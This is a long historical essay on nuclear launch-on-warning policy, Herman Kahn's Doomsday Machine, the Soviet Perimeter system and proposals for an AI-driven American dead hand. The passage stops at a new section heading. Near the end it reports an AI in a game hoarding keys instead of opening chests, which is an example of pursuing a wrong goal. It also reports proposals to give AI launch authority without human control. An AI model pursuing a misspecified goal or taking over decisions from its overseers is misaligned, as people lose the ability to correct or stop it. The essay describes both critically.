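York thought many of the people who proposed launch on warning were thoughtful and moderate. He objected that it left only between a few minutes and perhaps 20 to decide. A computer, "a pre-programmed President" or some pre-programmed delegate would have to make the decision. Nobody would have time to think about what the signals meant or check whether they were false. Whoever gave the order would be following a plan that "apolitical analysts in an antiseptic and unreal atmosphere" had worked out long before. In effect, York said, neither the president nor Congress would really take part in a decision to end civilisation.

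York's claim is a little too strong. A president with four minutes can't devise a new plan, but he can refuse to use the one he has, perhaps because an attack out of nowhere in a quiet week makes no sense to him. A computer would withhold a launch for that reason only if a programmer had foreseen it. York had a stronger case that the president would be choosing from plans already made and could do little to check the evidence.

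York asked the senators to consider the same policy in Soviet hands. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its deterrent in fixed land-based missiles, so it had more reason to launch them early, and more accurate American missiles were adding to the pressure. Its system would need a "hair trigger" to respond in time and a "stiff trigger" to avoid firing by accident. York called this a contradiction and asked whether Soviet engineers were sophisticated enough to solve it. Americans' safety would depend partly on that engineering, which they could not control.

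In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, a defence analyst on the National Security Council staff, wrote that the new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. If officers responded to the satellite alone, the president could face a false warning of attack every year. If they also waited for a radar with the same false alarm rate, and acted only when both alarms came within the same ten minutes, chance alone would produce such a coincidence about once in 50,000 years, because a year contains about 52,600 ten-minute periods. But waiting for the radar would use up 10 to 15 minutes of warning.

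The McDonnell Douglas analysts reasoned similarly, calling the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". That holds only if no single cause can set off both alarms. A fault in a computer that handles both signals could set off both, however good the sensors are.

York ended this part of his testimony by citing Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, who had said the previous summer that the systems for controlling weapons were becoming increasingly independent of the people who created them. Gromyko said people could no longer assess the results of so many instruments quickly enough, so their decisions "depend in the last analysis on the conclusions provided by computers". He added that governments must not become captives of events. York thought this was very similar to what his own committee had heard that spring. He wanted both countries to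 design their forces so that neither would gain by striking first or need a hair trigger.

### The missile-defence debate

Some support for launch on warning came from York's own side of the Safeguard debate. Leading opponents of missile defence, apparently including Senator Albert Gore Sr., had suggested that the United States could save its missiles by firing them on warning instead of building interceptors. The Nixon White House wanted to discredit this idea. In a paper for Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to use with newspaper columnists, Lynn called firing on warning "dangerous and irresponsible" and pointed out that half of the first reports from one type of long-range radar were false. His estimate for the satellite, one false alarm a year, was less helpful to the White House because it might sound tolerable to someone who expected other sensors to catch the error.

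Military planners had already considered the idea. In 1968 officers at SAC worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the silos to keep the missiles from launching. They thought firing on warning was the best military answer but politically unacceptable. They hoped the objections would fade as warning systems improved. McNamara, who had just left the Pentagon, would have been hard to persuade. A witness recalled him telling an Air Force general in the early 1960s that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

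Soviet officials suggested that such restraint was unrealistic. Georgy Arbatov, who headed the Soviet institute that studied the United States, told one of Kissinger's staff in 1969 that neither side would wait if it had warning of an attack. When the chief Soviet negotiator said something similar at the arms talks in April 1970, his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether governments should fire missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals". Smith called that very dangerous and later quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's hope that no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. The senior Soviet officer at the talks, General Ogarkov, suggested that the American military already assumed it in its manuals.

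Two other members of Smith's delegation disagreed about launch on warning. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, thought it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he feared that the growing threat to Minuteman might force the United States to adopt it. Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary, wanted the ability to launch on unambiguous warning but not necessarily a doctrine of doing so. He argued that this ability would make a Soviet attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition.

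### The option enters the war plan

Brown became secretary of defense in 1977, and two years later a version of his idea was in the American war plan. By then officials often called it launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the older and newer terms identically, as a launch after detection and before the first warhead lands. According to Blair, SAC used the newer term more narrowly, for a launch that commanders would delay until they had confirmation of an attack, but without waiting to see massive destruction.

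The Pentagon's own analysts had been lukewarm about launching under attack in a study of June 1978. They accepted that a credible ability to do so might strengthen deterrence, because Soviet leaders could not be certain of catching the missiles in their silos, but they did not think it could replace a less vulnerable missile force. They noted that the president and each of his possible successors would need to know the warning systems thoroughly. If communications with the president failed, someone would have to transfer his authority within minutes to a successor who was alive and properly briefed. The analysts also objected on principle, writing that a president *could* decide in a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do ...".

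Brown approved the option as an interim measure, and planners added it to the war plan on 1 October 1979. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wanted it removed. In a memorandum that autumn he argued that the sensors and computers were "just not good enough" for commanders to know whether an attack on the missiles had begun. He also thought planners had hardly considered the targets. Many of the missiles would hit silos that the Soviet Union had just emptied, and the missiles' explosions could destroy other American warheads arriving a few minutes later in a larger strike. Brzezinski probably did not pass the memorandum on.

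Blair became the most persistent critic of the policy. He had practised launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and he recalls that "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing". After leaving the Air Force, he studied nuclear command for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and the Brookings Institution. He argues that adding launch under attack to the war plan weakened earlier safeguards, such as the need to confirm that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already happened. If missiles are ready to launch almost instantly, there is less time to discover that a warning is false.

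The option began as a launch of Minuteman missiles alone, but during the 1980s planners expanded it to include bombers and submarine missiles. That gave the president a much larger attack to approve in the same few minutes.

### The case for keeping the option

Defenders of launch under attack replied that its main purpose was to prevent a war. Suppose a Soviet attack would destroy 950 of 1,000 American missiles if they stayed in their silos. A Soviet planner who is sure they will stay there expects 50 to survive. If he sees even one chance in four that the United States will launch them in time, he expects 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 50, or about 290 missiles. The United States gains this deterrent effect without promising to launch and without the president deciding anything in advance.

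Several officials therefore wanted Moscow to remain unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called the option "accident prone". Kissinger replied that the command system could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in the Soviets considering the Americans irrational on this point. President Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear targeting listed launch on warning as a capability, with plans prepared in advance, but did not make it policy. President Reagan's directive stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what the country would do.

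The RAND report of 1975 also supported developing the capability as a deterrent, but advised against announcing it. The report argued that saving the land-based missiles was not important enough to justify committing to launch them under attack. American submarines could already survive a first strike and destroy Soviet cities. Another few hundred missiles might do little to deter an attacker whom those submarines did not deter.

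The uncertainty that normally deters a Soviet planner could frighten him in a crisis. If he believes that the United States will launch its missiles at the first sign of an attack, he has more reason to watch for that launch and to prepare his own missiles to launch quickly. K. Wayne Smith, who directed programme analysis for the National Security Council, raised this problem in his comments on Brown's proposal. In 1978 American intelligence reported that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet land-based missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

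Paul Bracken, a former defence analyst, argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* that the greatest change in nuclear forces in 20 years was that warning and response had become more tightly coupled, so that each side's alert could set off the other's. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books compared this with 1914, when the railway timetables for mobilising armies left governments little room to stop. Those plans took two or three days to unfold, while a nuclear war might take 20 minutes. Odom had noticed the same resemblance after reading a history of how the First World War began.

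The option made war less likely only if it reduced the yearly chance of a deliberate Soviet attack by more than it increased the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. Nobody could make that comparison, because both numbers were small and unknown. The submarines probably meant that the option did little to prevent a deliberate attack, which favours the critics. But a president who kept the option and never used it on warning alone would have added little to the risk of a mistaken launch.

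### A lawsuit against launch on warning

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, to have the policy declared unconstitutional. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility backed the suit. A federal district court dismissed the case in 1984 because it raised political questions that judges were not competent to decide, and Johnson appealed.

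His complaint defined launch on warning as any set of procedures that allowed a retaliatory launch in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's hearing transcript in *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that a launch on a false warning would start a war that Congress had not declared. It would also transfer the president's power to wage war to a computer. She said Congress could fix the first problem by approving the policy, but not the second.

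John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether a court should be considering the policy at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. A judge asked if a nuclear launch could count as limited military action. Penrose answered that it would be limited in time, and the judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

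Penrose also used the short warning time to argue for the policy. A missile from a submarine off Washington might land in three minutes, and he doubted that the Constitution barred the government from building a way to respond. One of the judges thought the technology to respond would be a powerful deterrent. Another judge summarised Johnson's theory as a claim that no human being would take part in the decision. That summary went further than the later record supports, since a person still had to give the order under the war plan's option.

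The appeal failed in November 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the court upheld the dismissal on the new grounds that there was no evidence of an officially adopted launch-on-warning policy and that federal courts could not give advisory opinions. Launch under attack had been in the war plan for six years by then, but the documents were secret. The appeal might have failed even if they had been public, because the government could still have distinguished a plan the president was free to use from a policy of using it.

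At the same time, computer scientists were arguing about a system that might leave people even less to do. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to shoot down missiles in flight, would depend on software to manage the battle. David Parnas, who had resigned from a Pentagon panel on that software, said that a realistic test would take a practice nuclear war, and that perfecting the system would take several. In the e-mail digest *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, Neumann (1985) published a reply from Martin Moore, who had written software to destroy stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. Moore pointed out that nobody could fully test his system or the existing early-warning system either, but that engineers had made his system's risk of failure acceptably low. He expected that some system, perhaps one for launch on warning, would sooner or later have "life-and-death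 authority over the entire planet", and he wanted good engineers to work on it.

Moore's system had an easier job than a launch-on-warning computer, though. It had to recognise when a rocket was off course, which engineers had seen happen before. A computer judging whether a nuclear attack had begun would have had plenty of false alarms to learn from but no real attack.

### Promises of human control

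Governments have since promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, cites the 2022 defence strategy in which the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment that year in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In matching statements in 2024, President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that "there should be human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". These statements are declarations of policy, not treaties, and Russia was not a party to any of them. In December 2025, Dumbacher urged the Trump administration to reaffirm the American commitment and all nuclear powers to adopt the same rule.

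None of these promises guarantees the person any particular amount of time. A president with four minutes and a prepared list of attacks is a human in the loop, but he is also very close to what York meant by a pre-programmed president. In *Murphy's Law and the doomsday machine*, the physicist von Hippel (2012) estimated that the United States and Russia each had roughly 1,000 warheads on missiles ready to launch with about 15 minutes' warning. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president criticised the practice, but neither changed it. Dumbacher writes that both countries' forces are still prepared to launch on warning, although American policy allows the president to wait until a weapon has struck.

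The information that reaches the president could become harder to judge if artificial intelligence helps produce it. Dumbacher wants to keep AI out of early-warning systems, partly because engineers would have to train it on missile tests, space tracking and invented data. She also cites research showing that people with an average knowledge of AI tend to accept a machine's output without checking it. One of her proposals would lengthen the time to decide by requiring a period for intelligence officers to validate the evidence before a president acts on it. She argues that the United States can wait because it has forces that would survive a first strike.

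## Automatic retaliation: Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine and what was built

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine that would retaliate automatically, taking away even the few minutes a president might have to decide against launching. He used it to argue against automatic retaliation, though many people have thought he wanted to build it. The Soviet Union later developed a partly automatic system, Perimeter, that could send out launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. In 2019 two American writers proposed a similar system for the United States.

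### Kahn's three machines

Air Force Magazine reprinted Kahn's description in *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014). Kahn asked readers to assume that the United States could spend about $10 billion on a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers would protect it from attack, perhaps by burying it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

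Kahn distinguished three types of deterrence. Type I prevents a direct attack on the United States, Type II prevents other very serious aggression, such as an invasion of Western Europe, and Type III prevents smaller provocations. Apart from problems such as coding errors, the Doomsday Machine seemed to him the ideal Type I deterrent, because a Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be killing himself and his own people. An invasion of an ally would not trigger it, because no bombs would have exploded over the United States.

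The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine was meant to cover those cases. Its computer would be well informed about world affairs, and the United States would publish a detailed criminal code of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and publish its own code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine. Anyone drafting such a code would also face Wiener's problem of foreseeing every case, and a badly worded clause could destroy the world.

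The Homicide Pact Machine was less extreme. Neither side would own a device to destroy the world, but any attack would automatically destroy both countries. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks. Its main advantage, he thought, was that people would not be killed by their own equipment, and he remarked that practical men preferred being killed by the other side. He considered the idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

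Those people were Kahn's real target. In *Nuclear Philosopher* (Washington Examiner, 2005), a review of a Kahn biography, Edmund Levin explains that Kahn and his RAND colleagues opposed the Eisenhower administration's strategy of massive retaliation, which raised the prospect of an all-out nuclear strike in response to any significant provocation. Kahn told a group of SAC officers that they had "wargasms" rather than war plans. He was suggesting that if they really believed in massive retaliation, they should want the Doomsday Machine.

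### Six requirements for a deterrent

Kahn wanted a deterrent to meet six requirements. John Wohlstetter (2010) collected them in *Herman Kahn* for the Hudson Institute, the research centre Kahn helped to found.

| Requirement | How well the Doomsday Machine meets it |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Completely, since it kills everyone |
| Inexorable | Very well, since an attacker cannot reach it and nobody can lose his nerve |
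| Persuasive | Very well, since the rule is simple enough for anyone to understand |
| Cheap | Fairly well, at a price not far above the final cost given for SAGE |
| Not prone to accidents | Uncertain, since it has few parts but one coding error could end the world |
| Controllable | Not at all |

Kahn accepted that the machine might give deterrence the best chance of working, but he called it totally unsatisfactory because planners also had to consider what would happen if deterrence failed. A failure of the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Replacing the computer with a reliable human operator would not make the machine acceptable. Kahn doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power to end all human life.

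He also thought that a deterrent should not look too dangerous to the rest of the world. Perhaps two-thirds of the world's people did not regard the Cold War as their quarrel, he wrote, but they did feel that it was "their world". A weapon that threatened all of them to frighten Moscow would make enemies of countries that had taken neither side. The Soviet Union would see building it as the most provocative act short of an attack.

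Kahn had once been wary of discussing the machine in case "some colonel" wrote an official requirement for it, but he found that practically everyone thought the idea unacceptable. He believed that most decision-makers, if they had to choose, would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give way almost to the point of surrender, than have such a machine. Both superpowers also had too much to lose. He was less confident about future nuclear powers, some of which might be "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

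### Why it helps to have no choice

The machine is tempting because the threat of ordinary retaliation is hard to believe. Kahn pointed out that a president who calmed down after an attack would realise that he could not undo the damage. Revenge might then make less sense than trying to save what was left. A Soviet planner could work this out too, and might conclude that the American threat was a bluff.

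Suppose, using invented figures, that a ruthless leader would accept losing 10 million of his own people to destroy American power, and that retaliation would kill 100 million. If he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the president will retaliate, his expected loss is 5 million people, so he may attack. A machine that retaliates automatically raises the chance to nearly 100 percent and his expected loss to nearly 100 million, so he does not attack. The machine makes the country safer from attack because the president is no longer free to decide whether to retaliate.

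A government would prefer to have both the certainty of retaliation and the freedom to call it off. Kahn joked that SAC should make its commander's job hereditary and give it to someone like General LeMay, who really would hit the enemy hard. It should also make the assistant's job hereditary, with the duty of shooting LeMay when war broke out. This works only if the Soviet Union knows about LeMay but not the assistant. In reality, any arrangement that lets a government change its mind gives the enemy some reason to hope it will.

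A president who receives a false warning may hesitate long enough for someone to discover the error, but the machine acts on its sensors at once, and nobody can then change course. Suppose, in another invented example, that ordinary forces leave a 1 in 100 chance each year of a war that kills 100 million people, an average of 1 million deaths a year. The Doomsday Machine reduces the yearly chance of any disaster, including one caused by its own errors, to 1 in 1,000. But a disaster now kills everyone in the world, about 3 billion people in 1960, so the average triples to 3 million deaths a year even though disaster is ten times less likely. To do better than the ordinary forces, the machine would have to bring the chance below 1 in 3,000, and even then the comparison ignores that nobody would be left to rebuild.

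Kahn reported that when people had to choose, most preferred a system that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack over one that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 percent risk of accidental war. He wanted every nuclear power to fear accidental war enough to accept high costs and a considerable loss of military capability to prevent it.

### What the critics objected to

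Later writers have often confused the Doomsday Machine with the nuclear forces that actually existed, or treated it as something Kahn favoured, whereas his early critics mostly had other complaints. *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* (Times Higher Education, 2005) describes it as a giant computer linked to thousands of missiles, and as the ultimate extension of a policy that suited Kahn. Even Wohlstetter, who admires Kahn, says the Homicide Pact Machine would destroy the world.

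The most famous attack on Kahn's book appeared in *Scientific American* in 1961, written by James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor of the magazine. He asked whether Herman Kahn really existed, since "no one could think like this", and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". He objected to the book's tone and to the morality of planning for nuclear war, not to any particular device.

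He found plenty of material in Kahn's tone. In one passage that The New York Review of Books later singled out, a survivor tells a vomiting companion to get back to work because he has received only ten roentgens of radiation. The reviewer thought Kahn's loose vocabulary made him seem callous when he was probably only trying to be unemotional.

Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, answered that his critics were punishing the messenger. He argued that a surgeon has to concentrate on the operation, and that nobody expects a surgical textbook to caption a picture "a particularly deplorable tumor". When people complained of the icy rationality of places like RAND, he was tempted to ask whether they would "prefer a warm, human error". He also thought citizens of a democracy could not share in decisions about their own survival if officials discussed the subject only in secret.

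This is a reasonable defence of writing coldly about a terrible subject, but a weaker one of the conclusions. Surgeons know from many previous patients how an operation is likely to turn out, and analysts had no comparable experience of nuclear war. Kahn also complained that critics rarely attacked the analysts' methods, apart from irrelevant references to game theory and computers, though a serious attack on his own methods had appeared the year before.

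It came from Rudolf Peierls, a physicist whose wartime work had helped to start Britain's atomic bomb project. Peierls (1961), in *Agonising Misappraisal*, a review in *The Spectator*, accepted that Kahn's calculations were no doubt correct and objected to the assumptions behind them:

- The attacker would aim at missile and bomber bases and not waste weapons on cities.
- Production after the war would fall in proportion to the resources destroyed, without serious bottlenecks.
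- A government would still be working well enough to ration food, petrol and vehicles.
- Analysts could study blast, radioactivity and casualties one at a time, although survivors would face them all together.

The assumption about production shows how far such a calculation can go wrong. If half of a country's factories survived but only a tenth of its oil refineries, a proportional estimate might put output at nearly half the old level. In practice, factories that could not get fuel or deliveries would soon stop. Kahn admitted in the book that if all the effects came at once, "one cannot help but have some doubts". Peierls was staggered to find this admission on page 92, after so many tables. He did not believe the conclusion that, with enough preparation, the United States might in some circumstances tolerate the loss of all its major cities and perhaps 20 million casualties.

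Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, Kahn's biographer, reached a similar verdict in 2005. She thought it was folly to play down the scientific uncertainties about surviving a nuclear war, and worse than folly to ignore the morality of killing millions of innocent people. But she also thought Kahn's fiercest critics had slandered him. Levin, writing in the Washington Examiner, thought even her verdict was unfair, since Kahn often stressed the uncertainties and said that no policy-maker could comfortably go to war based on his speculations. Levin is right about the warnings, but Kahn also wrote that a nuclear war need not prevent "normal and happy lives" for most survivors and their descendants, a confident claim about a war with so many unknowns.

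Defenders pointed out that Kahn wanted to make such a war less likely. He supported a US promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a student reviewer in The Harvard Crimson counted at least 15 concrete arms control proposals in the book. The reviewer also predicted that the book would anger readers, and that their existing beliefs would almost entirely determine the direction of their anger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) compared Newman's charge of "bloodthirsty irrationality" with the view of the physicist Ralph Lapp, who had read the same book and classed Kahn as a supporter of disarmament. It said Lapp was probably closer to the truth.

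Norman Podhoretz, the editor of *Commentary*, wrote that to convince a sceptic that the balance of terror offered no security, he would recommend Kahn's works long before those of any pacifist. Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) quotes this remark and replies that the balance of terror did work in the end. But the absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence for that. If the chance of war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had about a 64 percent chance of getting through 45 years without one.

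### Could anyone have built it?

Kahn gave few technical details, so the physicist W. H. Clark worked some out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to Time's *Science fy for doomsday*, Clark first estimated that a ten-megaton hydrogen bomb would cost a little over $1 million and each further megaton only about $5,000, so a 1,000-megaton bomb would cost about $6 million. The extra megatons add so little because a hydrogen bomb needs only one expensive fission bomb as a detonator, which can ignite any amount of comparatively cheap fuel.

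Because most of the world would be far from the explosion, a large bomb would also need radioactive material that lasted long enough for the wind to carry it everywhere. Clark considered "salting" a bomb with sodium, which becomes intensely radioactive when it absorbs neutrons from the explosion. A 20,000-megaton bomb of this kind could contaminate 200,000 square miles so badly that people in basement shelters would die. But half of the remaining radioactive sodium decays every 15 hours, so less than one five-millionth would be left after two weeks.

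Cobalt would be much worse because its radioactive form takes about five years to decay by half, so more than 99 percent would remain after two weeks. Clark calculated that about 50,000 megatons of cobalt-salted bombs could in theory produce enough radioactivity to kill everyone on earth. At his prices, a single bomb of that size would cost roughly $250 million, one-fortieth of Kahn's figure, not counting the cobalt, the excavation and the computer.

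Clark still did not believe that the machine would kill everyone. Some people would survive in caves or deep shelters and emerge when the radioactivity had fallen. He concluded that extermination would take a major effort by one or both of the great powers, and that smaller countries could manage only "destroying most people and making the rest miserable". He was more worried that smaller countries could afford to build the bombs, which gave some support to Kahn's fear of desperate or ambitious governments.

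In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn estimated that the Doomsday Machine would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and he dismissed it as impractical and unlikely to affect international relations directly.

### Dr. Strangelove

Most people know the Doomsday Machine from Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which he adapted from the novel *Red Alert*. Kubrick met Kahn to discuss his theories and took some lines directly from *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn liked the film and jokingly asked whether he was entitled to a royalty, but Kubrick sternly told him that it did not work that way.

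In the film, a rogue American commander sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and one gets through. The Soviet Union has installed a machine that will respond to a nuclear explosion by destroying all human life, and nobody can switch it off. The Soviet leader had intended to announce it but had not yet done so. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that the purpose of such a machine is lost if its owner keeps it secret.

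Strangelove is right, because a doomsday machine deters an enemy only if he believes it exists. A secret machine exposes its owner to the danger of an error without protecting him. Publicity would not have solved everything. A threat can influence a government that is deciding whether to attack, but the American government in the film has not decided to attack and is trying to stop its own bomber. This accident would not have triggered Kahn's version, which required about five explosions. The designers could raise that number, but an enemy would then know he could use more bombs without setting off the machine.

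Writers disagree about how much of the character Dr. Strangelove comes from Kahn. The American Conservative considers him closer to Henry Kissinger or the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, although it traces the film's machine to Kahn. Ghamari-Tabrizi thinks Kubrick borrowed Kahn's sense of humour as much as he mocked it, because both men believed that sick jokes helped people talk about nuclear war.

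### Perimeter

During the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, which partly resembled these machines. Soviet officials feared a "decapitating" strike, in which American missiles would kill the leaders and destroy the central command posts before anyone could order retaliation. Americans had a similar fear about Soviet submarine missiles, but their official answer to false warnings was to rely on human safeguards. The National Security Archive contrasts this with the Soviet system, which may have kept such safeguards to a minimum.

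According to the Archive, Perimeter could carry out a semi-automatic strike under certain conditions, such as loss of contact with political or military leaders and the detonation of nuclear weapons. A few officers deep in an underground bunker could then launch special command rockets, which would transmit launch orders in flight to the missiles waiting in their silos. This system did not need working telephone lines or a surviving headquarters.

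| System | Trigger | People left in the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn's Doomsday Machine | About five nuclear explosions over the United States | None | The end of human life |
| The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* | A nuclear explosion in the Soviet Union | None | The end of human life |
| Perimeter, in the Archive's account | Lost contact with leaders, nuclear explosions and perhaps other conditions | A few officers in a bunker | Launch orders to the missiles |

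Perimeter was closer to Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine than to his Doomsday Machine, because it would retaliate against an enemy with ordinary missiles. The officers also made it less automatic than either, though how much they could decide is unclear. An officer who had lost contact with Moscow and saw nuclear explosions on his instruments might feel free to refuse, or he might regard the launch as already ordered. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer who criticised launch on warning, was uneasy that the system gave launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

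Some accounts leave out the officers. Andersen's 2023 *Atlantic* article, *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, describes a system that someone had to activate during a crisis. If a command centre outside Moscow then lost contact with the Kremlin, a machine would check for the flashes and radioactivity of a nuclear attack on the capital. If it detected them, it would launch all the remaining missiles by itself. Both accounts describe the same fear behind Perimeter and the same main signals. They differ on whether a person could still stop it, and only Russian records could settle that.

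Its later history is also uncertain. The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that the system may have been operational as late as the early 1990s. Andersen reports that in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it still existed and was on "combat duty", and that in 2018 a former commander said it had "even been improved". Neither commander's statement is independent evidence, since a country gains if its enemies believe it has such a system, whether or not the system works.

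Soviet leaders did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War, so it could not have deterred an American government that did not know it existed. It could still have given Soviet leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, but only if they trusted that it would ensure retaliation even if they were killed. An error in the system would have harmed both countries.

### Ellsberg's claim about ordinary forces

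Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked with Kahn at RAND and helped draft American nuclear war plans. In *Omnicide*, an extract from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, he claims that the United States and Russia each have a Doomsday Machine. He means the whole system of people, weapons, electronics, plans and training, rather than bombs buried at home. In his account, a warning or an expected attack might set this system in motion, and the consequences would destroy civilisation.

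Ellsberg's argument depends on nuclear winter, which Kahn and the war planners did not foresee. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted that their plans would kill about 600 million people. From 1983 scientists published papers describing how smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for a decade or more and destroy harvests around the world. Ellsberg believes that the war plans of the early 1960s would have starved nearly all of the 3 billion people then alive. In 1962 Popular Science's *Three Ways To End Life On Earth, According To 1962* named a drastic change of climate as one of Kahn's three routes to doomsday, alongside fire and radioactivity, and called it pure science fiction.

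If Ellsberg is right about the smoke, the ordinary forces could kill nearly as many people as Kahn's machine, though he accepts that some would probably survive. A computer would set off Kahn's machine after a fixed number of explosions, whereas launching the ordinary forces depends on people who can refuse to act at several points. Ellsberg replies that both countries keep their land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, so those people may have little chance to correct a mistake. For the first few decades, the ordinary forces also had the same flaw as the machine in the film, because nuclear winter could not deter anyone before it was known about.

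Ellsberg proposes dismantling the American Minuteman missiles, which he says would remove the threat of nuclear winter while leaving some danger of nuclear war. That claim is hard to reconcile with his statement that even a fraction of the existing arsenals could cause a nuclear winter, because the submarines and bombers would remain. His stronger argument is that removing the missiles would relieve a president of the pressure to use them before losing them. *Striking Second First*, a review in Inference, admires Ellsberg's book but notes that its index has no entry for deterrence. That is a serious gap, since anyone who wants to dismantle these forces has to consider whether they have prevented attacks.

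### Proposals for an American dead hand

Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology and Adam Lowther of the Louisiana Tech Research Institute argued in 2019 that the United States should build its own dead hand. As Andersen summarises their article, new weapons were shortening the time a president would have to order retaliation after an attack was detected. They wanted to back up the president with an artificial intelligence that could decide on a launch at computer speed.

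Deciding faster would not necessarily get a launch order out in time. In the submarine attack that Pentagon officials studied in 1981, the first warheads would hit the command system before anyone could finish sending the order. Even a computer that decided instantly would have been too late unless engineers also sped up the communications. A dead hand is more useful if it can survive the attack and give the order afterwards, as Perimeter was supposed to. But then it does not need to decide in seconds, and American submarines already offer another way to retaliate after a first strike.

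Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, responded to the idea soon after the article appeared. He said he could think of no stronger supporter of military AI than himself, but that nuclear command and control was "the one area I pause".

Other leaders might be less cautious in a crisis. In 2018 Jacquelyn Schneider, who later studied the SIGMA games, designed a war game in which an enemy is considering a nuclear strike and has a cyberweapon that may stop the president's orders from reaching his forces. People with relevant experience, including former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, have played it 115 times. Some gave officers at the missile sites authority to launch, and in many games players wanted to automate the launch completely. They feared that launch orders would not get through, the same fear that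 had led Soviet officials to build Perimeter.

The players seldom explained how the automation would work or whether anyone could install it before the crisis ended, so the game is better evidence of what frightened leaders might ask for than of what they would get. Schneider worries that leaders will turn to AI to reduce uncertainty without understanding the AI's own uncertainty. One reason for concern is that tiny changes to a picture can make image-recognition software mistake a panda for a gibbon, as researchers have shown. A warning system might similarly misread an unfamiliar event in the atmosphere.

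An automated system could also pursue the wrong goal. Andersen describes an AI that learned to collect keys and open treasure chests in a game. When its designers supplied more keys than chests, it began hoarding keys it could not use and only sometimes tried to open the chests. Wiener would have recognised the problem. A dead hand could fail in a similar way, because its first real use would be in conditions that nobody could reproduce in training.

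Two such systems could trigger each other. Michael Klare, a professor of peace and security studies, has warned of a "flash war", named after the sudden stock-market crashes that trading programs can cause. An American AI might misread submarine movements and begin preparing a strike, and a Chinese AI might detect the preparations and ready its own missiles. Each side would then have real evidence that the other was about to attack. This resembles the race that Kahn expected between two Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machines, except that neither government would have meant to threaten the other. Andersen wants a treaty to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. He concedes that it would be hard to enforce, because developing AI does not require anything as conspicuous as a missile silo or a uranium enrichment plant.

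## Fail-Safe and the fault that cannot be recalled

A Doomsday Machine is dangerous because it leaves nobody able to refuse. In *Fail-Safe* (1962), a novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, people hold all the important positions but still cannot stop an accidental American attack on Moscow. A component fails, a signal reaches six bombers, and the crews follow their training so faithfully that even the president can't call them back.

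The *Saturday Evening Post* serialised the story in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. According to *Time*, the book soon sold 280,000 copies, and film-makers paid $500,000 for the rights. Sidney Lumet's film came out two years later.

### How the accident happens

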